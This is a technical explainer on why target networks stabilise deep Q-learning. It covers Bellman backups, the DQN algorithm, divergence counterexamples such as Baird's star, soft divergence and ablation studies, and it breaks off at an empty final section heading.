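# Target networks in deep Q-learning: why they stabilise training and how much has been proved

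## What is a target network, and where does it sit in deep Q-learning?

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make decisions from rewards instead of worked examples. In deep Q-learning, one of its best-known methods, a neural network learns to predict how much long-run reward each available action will bring, and the agent mostly takes the action with the highest prediction. Nobody supplies the correct predictions, so the algorithm builds its training targets partly from the network's own current estimates. This practice, called bootstrapping, can make training oscillate or diverge.

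The usual remedy is a target network, a second copy of the network that changes slowly and is used only to compute the estimates in the targets. The network trained at every step is called the online network. Its weights are θ, and the target network's weights are θ⁻. Target networks became standard through the deep Q-network (DQN), a DeepMind system that learned to play Atari games from screen pixels. In *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning*, Lee (2026) calls target updates one of the most common stabilising techniques in the field, and adds that theory still does not fully explain what they do.

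### Values and backups

At each time step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a, receives a numerical reward r and moves to a next state s′. In an Atari game, the state is roughly what the screen shows, the actions are joystick moves, and the reward is the change in score. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The agent tries to get a high return, which is the sum of all future rewards, each multiplied by the discount factor γ once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

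The optimal action-value function, Q∗(s, a), is the highest expected return that any policy can achieve after taking action a in state s. An agent that knew Q∗ would not need to plan, because the best action in any state is simply the one with the largest Q∗. The function obeys the Bellman optimality equation:

Q∗(s, a) = E[ r + γ maxₐ′ Q∗(s′, a′) ]

Here E is the average over the rewards and next states that can follow. The value of an action is the reward it brings now plus the discounted value of the best action available afterwards.

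Without knowing Q∗, we can still put current estimates into the right-hand side to get a new estimate on the left. This is a Bellman backup. Suppose an action always earns a reward of 1, then half the time ends the game and half the time leads to a state whose two actions have estimated values 5 and 8. With γ = 0.9, the backup gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 × 8) = 4.6. The estimate of 8 may be wrong, but discounting shrinks the effect of that error on the result. Backing up every state and action at once multiplies the largest error in the table by at most γ, so repeated backups converge to Q∗ from any starting point.

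### From a table to a network

An exact backup requires the probabilities of every next state, which the agent rarely has. Q-learning works from single experiences instead. After each transition (s, a, r, s′) it moves one table entry a small way, set by the step size α, towards a target computed from that transition alone:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

If the current estimate in the example above is 6 and α = 0.1, a transition that continues the game has the target 8.2 and raises the estimate to 6.22. A transition that ends the game has the target 1 and lowers it to 5.5. Over many transitions the noise averages out. With finitely many states and actions, Q-learning converges to the optimal values as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate.

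No table can hold an entry for every possible Atari screen. The alternative is a function approximator: a formula Q(s, a; θ) with a limited number of weights θ that all states share. It may be a linear value function, which is a weighted sum of fixed features, or a deep neural network. Learning now changes weights instead of table entries:

θ ← θ + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′; θ) − Q(s, a; θ) ] ∇Q(s, a; θ)

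∇Q is the gradient, the direction in which a change of weights raises the prediction fastest. The rule looks like gradient descent on the squared gap between prediction and target, but the target also depends on θ, and the rule leaves out the effect of the weights on the target, which a true gradient would include. Researchers therefore call it a semi-gradient method. According to teaching material from McGill University (2022), semi-gradient methods converge less robustly than true gradient methods but are used because they typically learn much faster and can learn at every step without waiting for an episode to end.

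A network with a single weight θ shows the difference. Let the prediction for the current action be θ and the prediction for the best next action be θ/2, with r = 1, γ = 0.9 and θ = 4. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, so the error is −1.2. With α = 0.1, the semi-gradient step takes θ to 3.88, whereas the full gradient, which also counts the movement of the target, would take it to 3.934. The semi-gradient step also moves the target from 2.8 to 2.746, although nothing in the environment has changed. This does not happen in supervised learning, because the answers are fixed beforehand.

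### The DQN algorithm

DQN uses this update with a deep network and adds a replay memory and a target network. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the system, and the settings below come from that paper. Steps 5 and 7, and the second set of weights in step 1, follow the version DeepMind published in 2015.

1. Create an empty replay memory, give the online network random weights θ, and set θ⁻ = θ.
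2. Choose an action. With probability ε, take a random one; otherwise take the action with the highest Q(s, a; θ). Mnih and colleagues lowered ε from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames, so the agent explored widely at first and rarely later.
3. Carry out the action, observe r and s′, and store the transition (s, a, r, s′) in the replay memory. The memory held the most recent million frames, and new transitions overwrote the oldest.
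4. Draw a random minibatch of 32 transitions from the memory.
5. For each of them compute a target y. If s′ ended the game, y = r. Otherwise y = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′; θ⁻).
6. Take one gradient step on θ to reduce the average of (y − Q(s, a; θ))² over the minibatch, treating y as a constant.
7. After every m such updates, copy the online weights into the target network: θ⁻ ← θ. Then return to step 2.

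The replay memory and the target network address different problems. Successive frames of a game are nearly identical, so training on them in order would give the network long runs of almost the same example. Drawing experiences at random from a large memory breaks up these runs and lets the algorithm use each experience many times. It also makes the training data off-policy, since older versions of the policy produced most of what is in the memory. The target network affects only step 5. It requires storing a second set of weights but adds little other overhead, because the algorithm has to evaluate some network at s′ anyway. The DQN network has one output per action, so a single pass gives the values of all actions.

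Because of step 5, y also does not depend on θ from one copy to the next. The semi-gradient therefore has no missing term during that period, and the update in step 6 uses the true gradient of a loss function, estimated from a minibatch. The missing term comes back only through the copy in step 7. If m = 1, the copy follows every update and the algorithm is ordinary semi-gradient Q-learning again.

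### Whether the 2013 version had a target network

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) did not use a target network, although papers often cite it as if it had. In *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015), Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues describe their method as "similar to the target network used in" the 2013 paper, and *Competitive Experience Replay* (2019) lists that paper among its sources for the technique.

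The confusion is understandable, given how Mnih and colleagues set out the theory. They define a sequence of loss functions, one for each iteration i, and the target for iteration i uses the weights θᵢ₋₁ from the previous iteration, which stay fixed during the optimisation. By itself, this describes a frozen target. But they add that updating the weights after every time step gives the familiar Q-learning algorithm, and their pseudocode does this. It computes the target with θ, the same weights it updates in the next line, and has no second set of weights or copying step. The advantages they claim over standard online Q-learning all come from experience replay.

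Mnih and colleagues trained the 2013 system on seven Atari games for 10 million frames, with replay but without a target network. It beat all earlier learning methods on six of the games, and they saw no divergence in any experiment. The average predicted value on a fixed set of states also rose smoothly. They did not compare the system with a version that had a target network, so the results don't show whether one would have helped, but they do show that deep Q-learning does not always diverge without one.

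### Hard and soft updates

Step 7 is a hard update. The target network stays fixed for m training updates, called the target period, and then copies the current online weights. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows the period to count either environment steps or gradient steps, which differ whenever the agent takes several actions per update. *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning* (Weissmann, Aach and colleagues, 2026) calls the period the "target update frequency", so a higher "frequency" in that paper means less frequent copying.

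Lillicrap and colleagues introduced the soft update in deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a relative of DQN for tasks such as controlling a simulated robot arm, where the actions are continuous quantities like torques. Searching for the best of infinitely many actions at every step is too slow, so DDPG trains a second network, the actor, to propose an action, and a critic network to estimate its value. Both have target copies. After each training update the weights of each copy move a small fraction τ of the way towards the online weights:

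θ⁻ ← τθ + (1 − τ)θ⁻

Lillicrap and colleagues used τ = 0.001. Repeated soft updates make the target weights a weighted average of all past online weights, with older weights counting for less. With τ = 0.001, the average age of those weights is about 1,000 updates. Under a hard update, the age rises from zero to m and then resets, so it averages about m/2. At τ = 1, the soft update too becomes ordinary Q-learning. Lillicrap and colleagues acknowledged that a slow target delays the spread of new value estimates from one state to another, but in their experiments the gain in stability far outweighed this delay.

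### Earlier batch methods

The idea of computing targets from a frozen estimate is older than DQN. Gordon (1995), in *Stable Fitted Reinforcement Learning*, gave convergence results for two algorithms that approximate the Q function. Fitted Q-iteration is the form closest to a target network. Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel (2005) named it in *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning*, after describing the algorithm in an earlier paper. They credit Ormoneit and Sen (2002) with the same framework for kernel-based regression.

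Fitted Q-iteration starts from a fixed collection of transitions and an estimate Q that is zero everywhere. In each round it uses the previous round's estimate to compute the target r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) for every stored transition, then fits a new estimate to these targets from scratch with a standard regression method. In the first round the targets are just the rewards, so the new estimate predicts one step ahead. The second round's estimate predicts two steps ahead, and so on. Ernst and colleagues used regression trees, which split the inputs into regions and predict an average in each.

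*Neural Fitted Q Iteration* (Riedmiller, 2005) replaced the trees with a neural network. Riedmiller objected that in online Q-learning with networks, adjusting the weights for one state also changes the values of other states unpredictably, and that learning often took tens of thousands of episodes. His method kept all past transitions, computed their targets from the current network, trained on these fixed targets for several complete passes, and only then recomputed them. With 200 episodes of random behaviour, about two minutes of simulated time, all 50 repetitions of a simulated pole-balancing experiment produced a controller that never dropped the pole in testing. With 50 episodes, 23 of the 50 did.

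Riedmiller also co-authored the 2013 DQN paper, which describes neural fitted Q-iteration as perhaps its closest predecessor. The paper objects that each round of that method takes time in proportion to the size of the data set, whereas a minibatch update takes the same time however much data the agent has gathered. The target network of 2015 can be seen as a compromise. It restores the frozen targets of the batch methods and keeps the fast minibatch updates, but the targets change before the network has fully fitted them.

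### The regression hypothesis

This history suggests why target networks help. While θ⁻ is fixed, the online network faces an ordinary regression problem, with fixed targets for a given set of transitions, and practitioners know how to solve such problems reliably. Weissmann and colleagues show that in the tabular case, m updates against a frozen target are exactly m steps of stochastic gradient descent on the same objective. The mean of the targets minimises the squared error, so running the regression to convergence gives a full Bellman backup.

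In the one-weight example, freezing the target at 2.8 and training to convergence gives θ = 2.8. The next frozen target is 1 + 0.45 × 2.8 = 2.26, then 2.017, and the sequence converges to 1.818, where prediction and target agree. Lillicrap and colleagues made a similar point when they wrote that slowly changing targets bring the problem closer to supervised learning.

It is a hypothesis, though, and it has at least two weak points. First, DQN takes only m noisy steps on each regression instead of solving it, its data set grows as the agent plays, and the soft update never holds the target fixed. Second, even solving every regression perfectly would not be enough, because the sequence of solutions must also converge, and Ernst and colleagues warned that some regression methods don't guarantee this. *Learning to Play* (2026) likewise cautions that the fundamental reasons for instability with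 function approximation remain in DQN. Theory and experiment can test the hypothesis, because it implies that as m grows, Q-learning with a target network should behave more like fitted Q-iteration, converging and failing in the same cases.

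## Why can Q-learning become unstable when values are approximated?

Bootstrapped learning can diverge with only two states and a single weight, even without a neural network, noise or a choice between actions. Q-learning is a form of temporal-difference (TD) learning, which takes one small step towards a bootstrapped target at each update and then recomputes the target for the next. When only one action is available, the max in Q-learning's target has no effect, and Q-learning reduces to the simplest form of TD learning.

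### One weight and two states

The first state has the feature 1 and the second has the feature 2, so a weight θ gives them the estimated values θ and 2θ. The first state always leads to the second, and every reward is zero, so both true values are zero and θ = 0 represents them exactly. Suppose the training data contain only the transition from the first state to the second.

Take γ = 0.9, α = 0.1 and a starting weight of 1. The prediction for the first state is 1 and its target is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the error is 0.8 and the update raises θ to 1.08. This should have brought the prediction closer to the target. But the target has moved to 0.9 × 2.16 = 1.944, and the error has grown to 0.864. In general:

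θ ← θ + α(2γθ − θ) = [1 + α(2γ − 1)] θ

With these settings, every update multiplies the weight by 1.08, so it doubles about every nine updates and passes 2,000 within 100, although the correct value is zero. A negative starting weight diverges to minus infinity at the same rate.

This happens because both estimates depend on the same weight. Raising θ raises the prediction by the same amount and the target by 1.8 times as much. A smaller step size only slows the growth: with α = 0.01 the weight doubles every 87 updates instead of every nine. The weight diverges at any step size if γ is above 0.5. Learning settled at 1.818 in the earlier example because the next action's prediction was half the current one instead of double, so the target moved by only 0.45 for each unit of change in the prediction.

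The divergence also depends on which transitions are missing from the data. Suppose the second state leads back to itself, again with zero reward. An update on that transition has the error 0.9 × 2θ − 2θ = −0.2θ, and since the feature is 2, it multiplies θ by 0.96. An agent that followed this process would leave the first state once and then stay in the second, so its updates would shrink θ towards zero. θ also shrinks if the data contain two transitions from the second state for each one from the first, since 1.08 × 0.96² is just below 1. At γ = 0.99 the updates from the second state are much weaker, and it takes 24 of them to offset one from the first. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) analyses this case with 99% of the data coming from the first state, and finds that the average update drives the weight away from zero.

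### Why a table is safe

In a table, the two states have separate entries. If the entries start at 1 and 2, the same updates move the first towards 1.8 and leave the second at 2, so the target stays at 1.8. The first entry settles, though at the wrong value because no data correct the second.

When values are stored in a table, a Bellman backup always shrinks the largest error, a property called contraction. Taking the maximum over the next actions can't produce an error larger than the largest error among their estimates, averaging over next states can't increase the largest error, and discounting then shrinks whatever error is left.

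With function approximation, the backed-up values must then be fitted using shared weights. In the two-state example, θ = 1 gives estimates of 1 and 2, so the largest error is 2. Backing up both states gives 1.8 for each, which reduces the largest error to 1.8. But no single θ gives both states the same non-zero value. The least-squares fit, weighting both states equally, is θ = 1.08, which gives estimates of 1.08 and 2.16. The largest error is now 2.16, larger than before the backup.

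### Why on-policy data make linear TD learning converge

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that the weights in TD learning with a linear value function converge with probability 1 when the data are one endless trajectory of the fixed policy being evaluated. The proof also assumes that the policy can reach every state from every other, that the features are linearly independent, and that the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. It needs some further technical conditions, which hold automatically when there are finitely many states. The limit solves the projected Bellman equation, which means that a backup followed by a refit within the linear class leaves the estimate unchanged.

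The proof replaces the largest error with a root-mean-square error that weights each state by how often the policy visits it. In a long trajectory, the next states are the current states shifted by one step, so they have the same distribution, and a backup still multiplies the error by at most γ. A least-squares fit to on-policy data uses the same weighting, so it can't increase this error, and a backup followed by a fit still shrinks it. With off-policy data, the fit weights the states differently and can increase the error by more than the backup reduced it.

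Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also proved a converse. For any fixed sampling distribution over two or more states, and any discount factor close enough to 1, TD learning diverges on some problem with zero costs and a single feature. No fixed sampling scheme, such as drawing all states equally often, prevents divergence on every problem, because the right distribution depends on the transitions between states.

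Estimates that converge can still be inaccurate. For the one-step method, the final error is at most 1/√(1 − γ²) times the smallest error the features allow. This factor is about 2.3 at γ = 0.9 and 7.1 at γ = 0.99.

*Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods* (Fellows, Smith and Whiteson, 2023) gives a sufficient condition for linear TD learning to be stable with on-policy or off-policy data. For every setting of the weights, γ times the root-mean-square value at the next state-action pairs must be smaller than the root-mean-square value at the pairs in the data. With on-policy data, the two averages are equal, so γ < 1 is enough. In the two-state example, the first quantity is 1.8|θ| and the second is |θ|, so the condition fails.

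### The deadly triad

Researchers call the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data the deadly triad, because value learning can diverge when all three are present. The two-state example shows what each one contributes:

- Function approximation lets an update to one state change the estimate at another, including the estimate inside the target.
- Bootstrapping makes the target depend on that estimate at all. If the target were the complete observed return, which is zero, each update would multiply θ by 0.9 and the weight would shrink to the right answer.
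- Off-policy data leave out the transitions that would pull the weight back down.

Function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning are each hard to give up. Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021), in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, point out that function approximators usually cope better with large problems, bootstrapped targets usually vary less than complete returns, and learning from another policy's data is usually safer and more efficient. DQN uses all three. Its learning would be off-policy even without the replay memory, because its target assumes the best next action, whatever the agent actually did.

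Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018) also emphasise, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, that each ingredient can be stronger or weaker. Bootstrapping gets weaker if the target adds up n observed rewards before using an estimate, because the estimate is then multiplied by γⁿ instead of γ. In the two-state example with γ = 0.9, the target after seven steps is 2 × 0.9⁷ × θ, or about 0.96θ. This is smaller than the prediction, θ, so the weight shrinks, which shows that all three ingredients can be present without causing divergence.

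### Baird's star

The two-state example can seem contrived because one weight serves both states and the data leave out one of them. A counterexample that Leemon Baird published in 1995 avoids both problems. The version now in common use has six outer states and one central state, and every reward is zero. The estimated value is 2θᵢ + θ₈ for outer state i and θ₇ + 2θ₈ for the central state. The policy under evaluation always moves to the central state. The policy that collects the data moves there one time in seven and otherwise moves to a random outer state, so the data cover all seven states equally.

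If θ₇ is 10, the other weights are 1 and γ is 0.99, then the outer estimates are 3, the central estimate is 12, and the target for every state is 0.99 × 12 = 11.88. Each outer state has an error of 8.88, which pushes the shared weight θ₈ up, while the central state's error of −0.12 pushes it down slightly. With a step size of 0.01 and averaged updates, one sweep over all states raises the outer estimates by about 0.127 and their target by about 0.150. This is the same loop as before, because θ₈ counts once in the outer estimates and twice in the target.

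The eight weights can represent any set of values for the seven states, including the true ones, so a lack of capacity is not the problem. Noise is not the problem either, because the weights still diverge, at any positive step size, when each update uses exact averages instead of samples. They converge if the only change is to update each state as often as the policy under evaluation visits it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also concludes that instability isn't merely a product of large neural networks, since the example contains none.

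### Divergence with on-policy data

On-policy data reliably prevent instability only for linear value functions. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy constructed a counterexample for a nonlinear function with one weight, using a three-state process with zero costs, a fixed policy and on-policy data. As the weight grows, the point whose coordinates are the three estimated values spirals outwards in a plane around the origin, where the true values lie.

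A backup moves the point towards the origin but also rotates it around the origin. The nearest point on the spiral to this rotated target is further along the curve, and so further from the origin than the starting point. Repeating the step keeps moving the estimates outwards. TD learning with small steps behaves the same way, so both the weight and the values diverge. This cannot happen with a linear function, because the representable functions form a flat subspace and projecting onto it never increases the distance from the origin.

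Bootstrapping can therefore fail in ways the triad does not cover. But Tsitsiklis and Van Roy call their function somewhat contrived, and they leave open whether the same thing can happen with neural networks. They also analyse the average direction of the updates, not the full random algorithm.

### Does linear Q-learning diverge?

All of these examples evaluate a fixed policy. Q-learning also changes the policy it is estimating, because the max in the target selects different actions as the weights change, and the convergence theorem does not cover this. Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro (2008), in *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, found a sufficient condition for linear Q-learning to converge when a fixed policy collects the data. Roughly, the features of the actions this policy takes must dominate those of the greedy actions, by a margin that grows with γ. They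 call the condition quite restrictive. If all actions have features of the same size, it can hold only for γ below about 0.71, well below the 0.99 usually used in Atari experiments.

In *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L²*, Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025) proved that the weights of unmodified linear Q-learning converge to a bounded set, and gave a rate for this. Their result builds on a 2024 result by Sean Meyn and qualifies the conclusion of many researchers that linear Q-learning is liable to diverge. The proof requires the agent to choose its actions from its current estimates, favouring the higher ones but keeping some uniform exploration. The agent must also scale this preference down as the weights grow, so that large weights do not by themselves make it greedier. *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) conjectures that other exploration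 rules with the same scaling would work too.

The results are compatible with the counterexamples because the counterexamples use a fixed data distribution, which doesn't depend on the estimates. An agent that acts on its own estimates keeps visiting the states it overrates, and so collects data that can correct those estimates. The guarantee is weaker than convergence, since weights can stay in a bounded set without ever settling, and the values they give may be poor.

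### Three things called instability

Papers on deep Q-learning use "instability" to mean at least three things. The first is divergence in the strict sense, where the weights or values grow without limit, as in the counterexamples.

The second is what van Hasselt and colleagues call soft divergence. Their Atari agents received rewards clipped to between −1 and 1 and used γ = 0.99, so no return could exceed 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100 in absolute value. They count a run as soft-divergent if any of its estimates exceeds this bound. Estimates often rose above a million and then came back below 100. Soft divergence was common in plain Q-learning, but no run became unbounded. The threshold catches only gross errors, because realistic returns in these games are usually far below 100. An estimate of 60 for a true value of 5 would not be counted.

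Van Hasselt and colleagues reproduced the sharp rise and the return to zero by adding one trainable number u to the two-state example, which makes the estimates θ(1 + u) and θ(2 + u). As u grows, the ratio between the two estimates falls from 2 towards 1, and once γ times this ratio is below 1, the target no longer rises faster than the prediction. Neural networks can also change their features during training, which may partly explain why they recover, but a two-parameter model is weak evidence for that.

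The third kind is oscillation, where the weights stay bounded but the policy and its score keep changing. If two actions have nearly equal estimates, a small update can change which one is greedy. The agent then visits different states, and the new data can reverse the change. Gordon proved in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* that two on-policy algorithms can do nothing worse than oscillate in this way. They are V(0), which trained the backgammon program TD-Gammon, and SARSA(0), a relative of Q-learning that bootstraps from the action the agent actually takes next. *On the Convergence of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) extends this kind of result to a version of SARSA that projects the weights back into a fixed ball. It shows that if the rewards are not too large, the weights end up in a region much smaller than the ball.

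One kind of instability does not imply the others. Van Hasselt and colleagues saw some Q-learning runs score reasonably well with value estimates around 1,000, probably because the errors left the ranking of the actions roughly intact. An agent's score can also swing widely while its value estimates remain plausible.

### Overestimation is a separate problem

Values can also be too high because of the max in the target. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and their estimates are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The larger estimate is +1 three times out of four, so the maximum averages 0.5 although the best action is worth 0. This bias appears even when values are stored in a table, and bootstrapping passes it back to earlier states. The loop in the two-state example occurs without this bias, since there is only one action, but the two problems can combine because the loop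 can amplify errors caused by overestimation.

Double Q-learning reduces the bias by choosing the action with one set of weights and evaluating it with another. In the example, if the second set of estimates is independent of the first, the chosen action's value averages 0, as it should. Double DQN uses the networks that are already there:

y = r + γ Q(s′, argmaxₐ′ Q(s′, a′; θ); θ⁻)

The online network picks the action and the target network estimates that action's value. The correction is only partial because the target network is an older copy of the online network and shares many of its errors.

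This target both reduces overestimation and bootstraps from a slowly changing copy. To separate the two effects, van Hasselt and colleagues tested inverse double Q-learning, in which the target network picks the action and the online network evaluates it. This variant reduces overestimation but still bootstraps from the weights it is updating. It had fewer soft-divergent runs than plain Q-learning but more than double Q-learning, so overestimation and bootstrapping from the weights being updated both contribute to the instability.

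## What happens in practice when the target network is removed?

Mnih and colleagues did not test a target network in 2013, but DeepMind's 2015 paper on DQN did. The researchers trained the agent on five Atari games with and without experience replay, and with and without a target network. Parr (2025), in *DQN and Atari Games*, a set of lecture slides, gives the scores rounded to whole points:

| Game | Neither | Target network only | Replay only | Both |
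|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 |
| Enduro | 29 | 142 | 831 | 1,006 |
| River Raid | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,103 | 7,447 |
| Seaquest | 276 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 |
| Space Invaders | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 |

With replay in place, removing the target network lowered the score in all five games: by 17% in Enduro, 24% in Breakout and Space Invaders, 45% in River Raid and 72% in Seaquest. Removing replay and keeping the target network lowered scores by 61% to 97%. Removing replay lowered the score more than removing the target network did in every game except Seaquest.

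The target network also helped when replay was removed, but it did not make up for the loss. In Breakout, it raised the score from 3 points to 10, while the agent with both scored 317. This is expected because replay and the target network address different problems.

The table has one score per cell and no measure of how much scores varied between runs. Results in deep reinforcement learning often depend heavily on the random seed, so the gaps of a quarter or less in three of the games are weak evidence on their own. The evidence is stronger taken together because all five games favour the target network, which would happen by chance only one time in 32 if it made no difference.

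The researchers tried only three step sizes for each combination. Training without a target network may need a smaller step size than training with one, so a finer search might have narrowed the gap. They also trained these agents for only 10 million frames, compared with 50 million for the paper's main results.

Each score is the best average that the agent reached in regular evaluations during training. An agent that climbed to 800 points and then collapsed would get the same score as one that stayed at 800, so the table may understate how unstable the agents without a target network were.

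### How often the value estimates blow up

Van Hasselt and colleagues measured stability directly, with far more runs. They built 336 versions of DQN by combining four ways of computing the target, three return lengths (one, three or ten steps), four network sizes and seven ways of sampling from the replay memory. Six of the seven sampling methods used prioritised replay, which draws transitions with large errors more often. They trained every version three times on each of 57 Atari games, for a total of 57,456 runs of about 20 million frames each. In versions with a target network, that network copied the online weights every 2,500 agent steps, or 625 training updates.

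Plain Q-learning, which has no second network, soft-diverged in 61% of runs, and inverse double Q-learning did so in 33%. Ordinary DQN targets and double Q-learning were the most stable. Double Q-learning soft-diverged in about 10% of runs at every network size.

The most informative comparison for target networks is between inverse double Q-learning, with 33% soft divergence, and double Q-learning, with 10%. Both reduce overestimation, but inverse double Q-learning takes its bootstrap values from the online network, while double Q-learning takes them from the target network. Bootstrapping from the target network removed roughly two thirds of the soft divergence that remained under inverse double Q-learning.

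No run overflowed the computer's number format, which was the criterion for outright divergence. About 14,000 of the runs used plain Q-learning, so the unlimited growth in the two-state example seems to be rare in deep networks even without a target network.

The return length changed the results as much as the target network did. Plain Q-learning soft-diverged in 94% of runs with one-step returns and in 21% with ten-step returns. This drop is surprisingly large, because ten-step returns only reduce the factor on the bootstrapped estimate from 0.99 to about 0.90. Stronger prioritisation in the replay raised the soft-divergence rate from 52% to 77% for plain Q-learning and from 2% to 23% for double Q-learning. A target network therefore lowers the risk, but an agent with strongly off-policy data can still soft-diverge fairly often.

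The 94% does not necessarily contradict the 2013 paper, which used one-step targets without a target network and reported smooth value estimates. Mnih and colleagues tracked the average prediction over a fixed set of states, whereas van Hasselt and colleagues tracked the single largest estimate, and the average can stay smooth even when a few estimates are extreme. Most of the 2018 runs also used prioritised replay, which the 2013 agent did not have.

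Soft divergence usually coincided with poor scores, but the best-scoring of the 336 configurations had no target network. It combined plain Q-learning with ten-step returns, a large network and uniform replay. With so many configurations and three runs of each, luck probably contributed to the top score, so this is not good evidence that plain Q-learning is better. It does show that an agent without a target network can score well if its returns are long enough.

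### Small problems with exact answers

Nobody knows the correct values for Atari games, so Atari experiments cannot measure how far off the estimates are. In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019) used eight small environments where they could compute the correct values, including gridworlds and simplified versions of the pendulum and Mountain Car control tasks. They ran fitted Q-iteration with neural networks, using exact backups for every state and action, which isolated the effect of the moving target from sampling noise and changes in the data distribution.

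To slow the target down, they moved it only part of the way towards each new backup:

target = τ × (backup of the old estimate) + (1 − τ) × (old estimate)

The fraction τ plays the same role here as in a soft update. At τ = 1, the target moves fully to the new backup in every round. Smaller values slow learning, because with a table of values each round multiplies the largest error by 1 − τ + τγ instead of γ. With γ = 0.9, the error halves in about seven rounds at τ = 1 and in 69 rounds at τ = 0.1.

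In most cases τ = 1 learned fastest and reached the best final performance. Slower targets gave slightly better final performance only with the two smallest networks, which had two layers of 4 or 16 units. Fu and colleagues suggest that a slow target may help when the network is too weak to fit the backed-up values accurately, and that the other remedy is a larger network. Only 0.9% of their experiments with function approximation diverged.

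Even at τ = 1, every run in this experiment used a frozen target and fitted it completely before moving on, so none of the runs corresponds to DQN without a target network. The experiment tested whether slowing the target further helps once each regression is solved, and mostly it did not. This doesn't contradict the 2015 ablation, but it is evidence against the idea that a moving target is harmful in itself. Fu and colleagues concluded that sampling error and limits on what the network can represent affected performance more than moving targets or changing data.

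Their experiments with sampled data also complicate the regression hypothesis. When the algorithm learned from a replay memory instead of exact averages, an intermediate number of gradient steps per sample worked best. Too few made learning slow, and too many made it fast at first but then led to overfitting. Stopping each regression at the best moment gave a modest improvement, though the researchers could identify that moment only because they knew the right answers. So DQN's failure to finish fitting its frozen targets may be partly an advantage when data are limited.

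The two studies disagree about whether larger networks are more stable, though both found that they performed better. Fu and colleagues found that larger networks came closer to the best solution they could represent and were less affected by failures to converge. In the Atari runs, plain Q-learning soft-diverged more often with larger networks (67%) than with small ones (53%). A likely reason for the disagreement is that a large network can fit a frozen set of targets almost perfectly given enough time, but DQN takes a single minibatch step at a time, and each step can also change the estimates at other states.

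### Tasks where a target network made Q-learning worse

The clearest contrary evidence is in an appendix to *Gradient Temporal-Difference Learning with Regularized Corrections* (2020). In that paper, Ghiassian, Patterson and colleagues proposed a new learning algorithm and compared it with Q-learning, using neural networks without target networks. They used two classic control tasks, Mountain Car and Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), and two games from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. They tried a range of step sizes for every algorithm and averaged 200 runs for each control task and 30 for each MinAtar game.

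They then repeated the neural-network experiments with a target network that copied the online weights every 4, 64 or 256 updates, and kept the other settings the same. Q-learning still performed well, but the target network made it worse on these tasks.

This evidence is stronger than the 2015 ablation because it comes from many runs and a step-size search. However, the appendix was a check on a different algorithm, and its tasks are much simpler than full Atari games, so they may cause less instability for a target network to reduce.

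Q-learning without a target network was not entirely stable on these tasks either. In Mountain Car, its largest value estimates spiked occasionally. When Ghiassian and colleagues made the data more off-policy, with ten updates per step and prioritised replay, the estimates became clearly unstable. The average learning curve still looked about the same as those of the more stable algorithms, so comparing scores alone would not have revealed the instability. As in the Atari runs, unrealistic values did not always harm the agent's behaviour.

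A target network can hurt training because its estimates are out of date. Pleiss, Harrison and Schiffer (2026), in *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, tracked DQN's weights between copies on four MinAtar games. In 97.8% of their snapshots, the online network was closer to the next target network than the current target network was, and on average its distance was about a third smaller. They describe a trade-off in which copying less often makes the targets steadier but also more out of date.

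Piché, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Target Networks*, found the same trade-off in a two-state problem, where a target network slowed both convergence and divergence. If Q-learning would have converged anyway, the target network only delays it. This could explain why the target network helped in Seaquest and hurt in Mountain Car, but nobody has shown that this is the reason.

### Newer agents

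Pleiss and colleagues write that target networks are still the default in value-based reinforcement learning, and they cite the 2015 DQN paper on the danger of training without one. Agents have changed a lot since that paper, so the old ablation scores are a poor guide to how much a current agent would lose without a target network.

*Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a partial removal in a newer agent, MR.Q, which uses one network, the encoder, to learn a representation of states and actions, and estimates values from that representation. The ablation removed the slow copy of the encoder but kept the target network for the values. The average score fell from 6,901 to 3,970 on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, but only from 12,939 to 12,838 on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot.

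The Ant result is unlikely to be noise, since the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap (6,261 to 7,482 with the target network, and 2,468 to 5,509 without). The interval is also more than twice as wide without the target network, which suggests that some runs did much worse than others. Removing the target network from the same agent lowered the score by 42% on Ant and by almost nothing on another task, so a test on only one of them could have suggested either that removal does serious harm or that it makes little difference.

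This ablation doesn't show how much the value target network contributes, because the encoder's slow copy affects how the agent learns its representation and doesn't supply the values in the Bellman backup. Many papers that do remove the value target network also change the algorithm in other ways. Piché and colleagues, for example, bootstrapped from the online network but added a penalty for moving away from older predictions, and improved on target-network agents in Atari. Their result shows how well the penalty works as a replacement, but an agent with neither the target network nor the penalty might do much worse.

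### Size of the benefit

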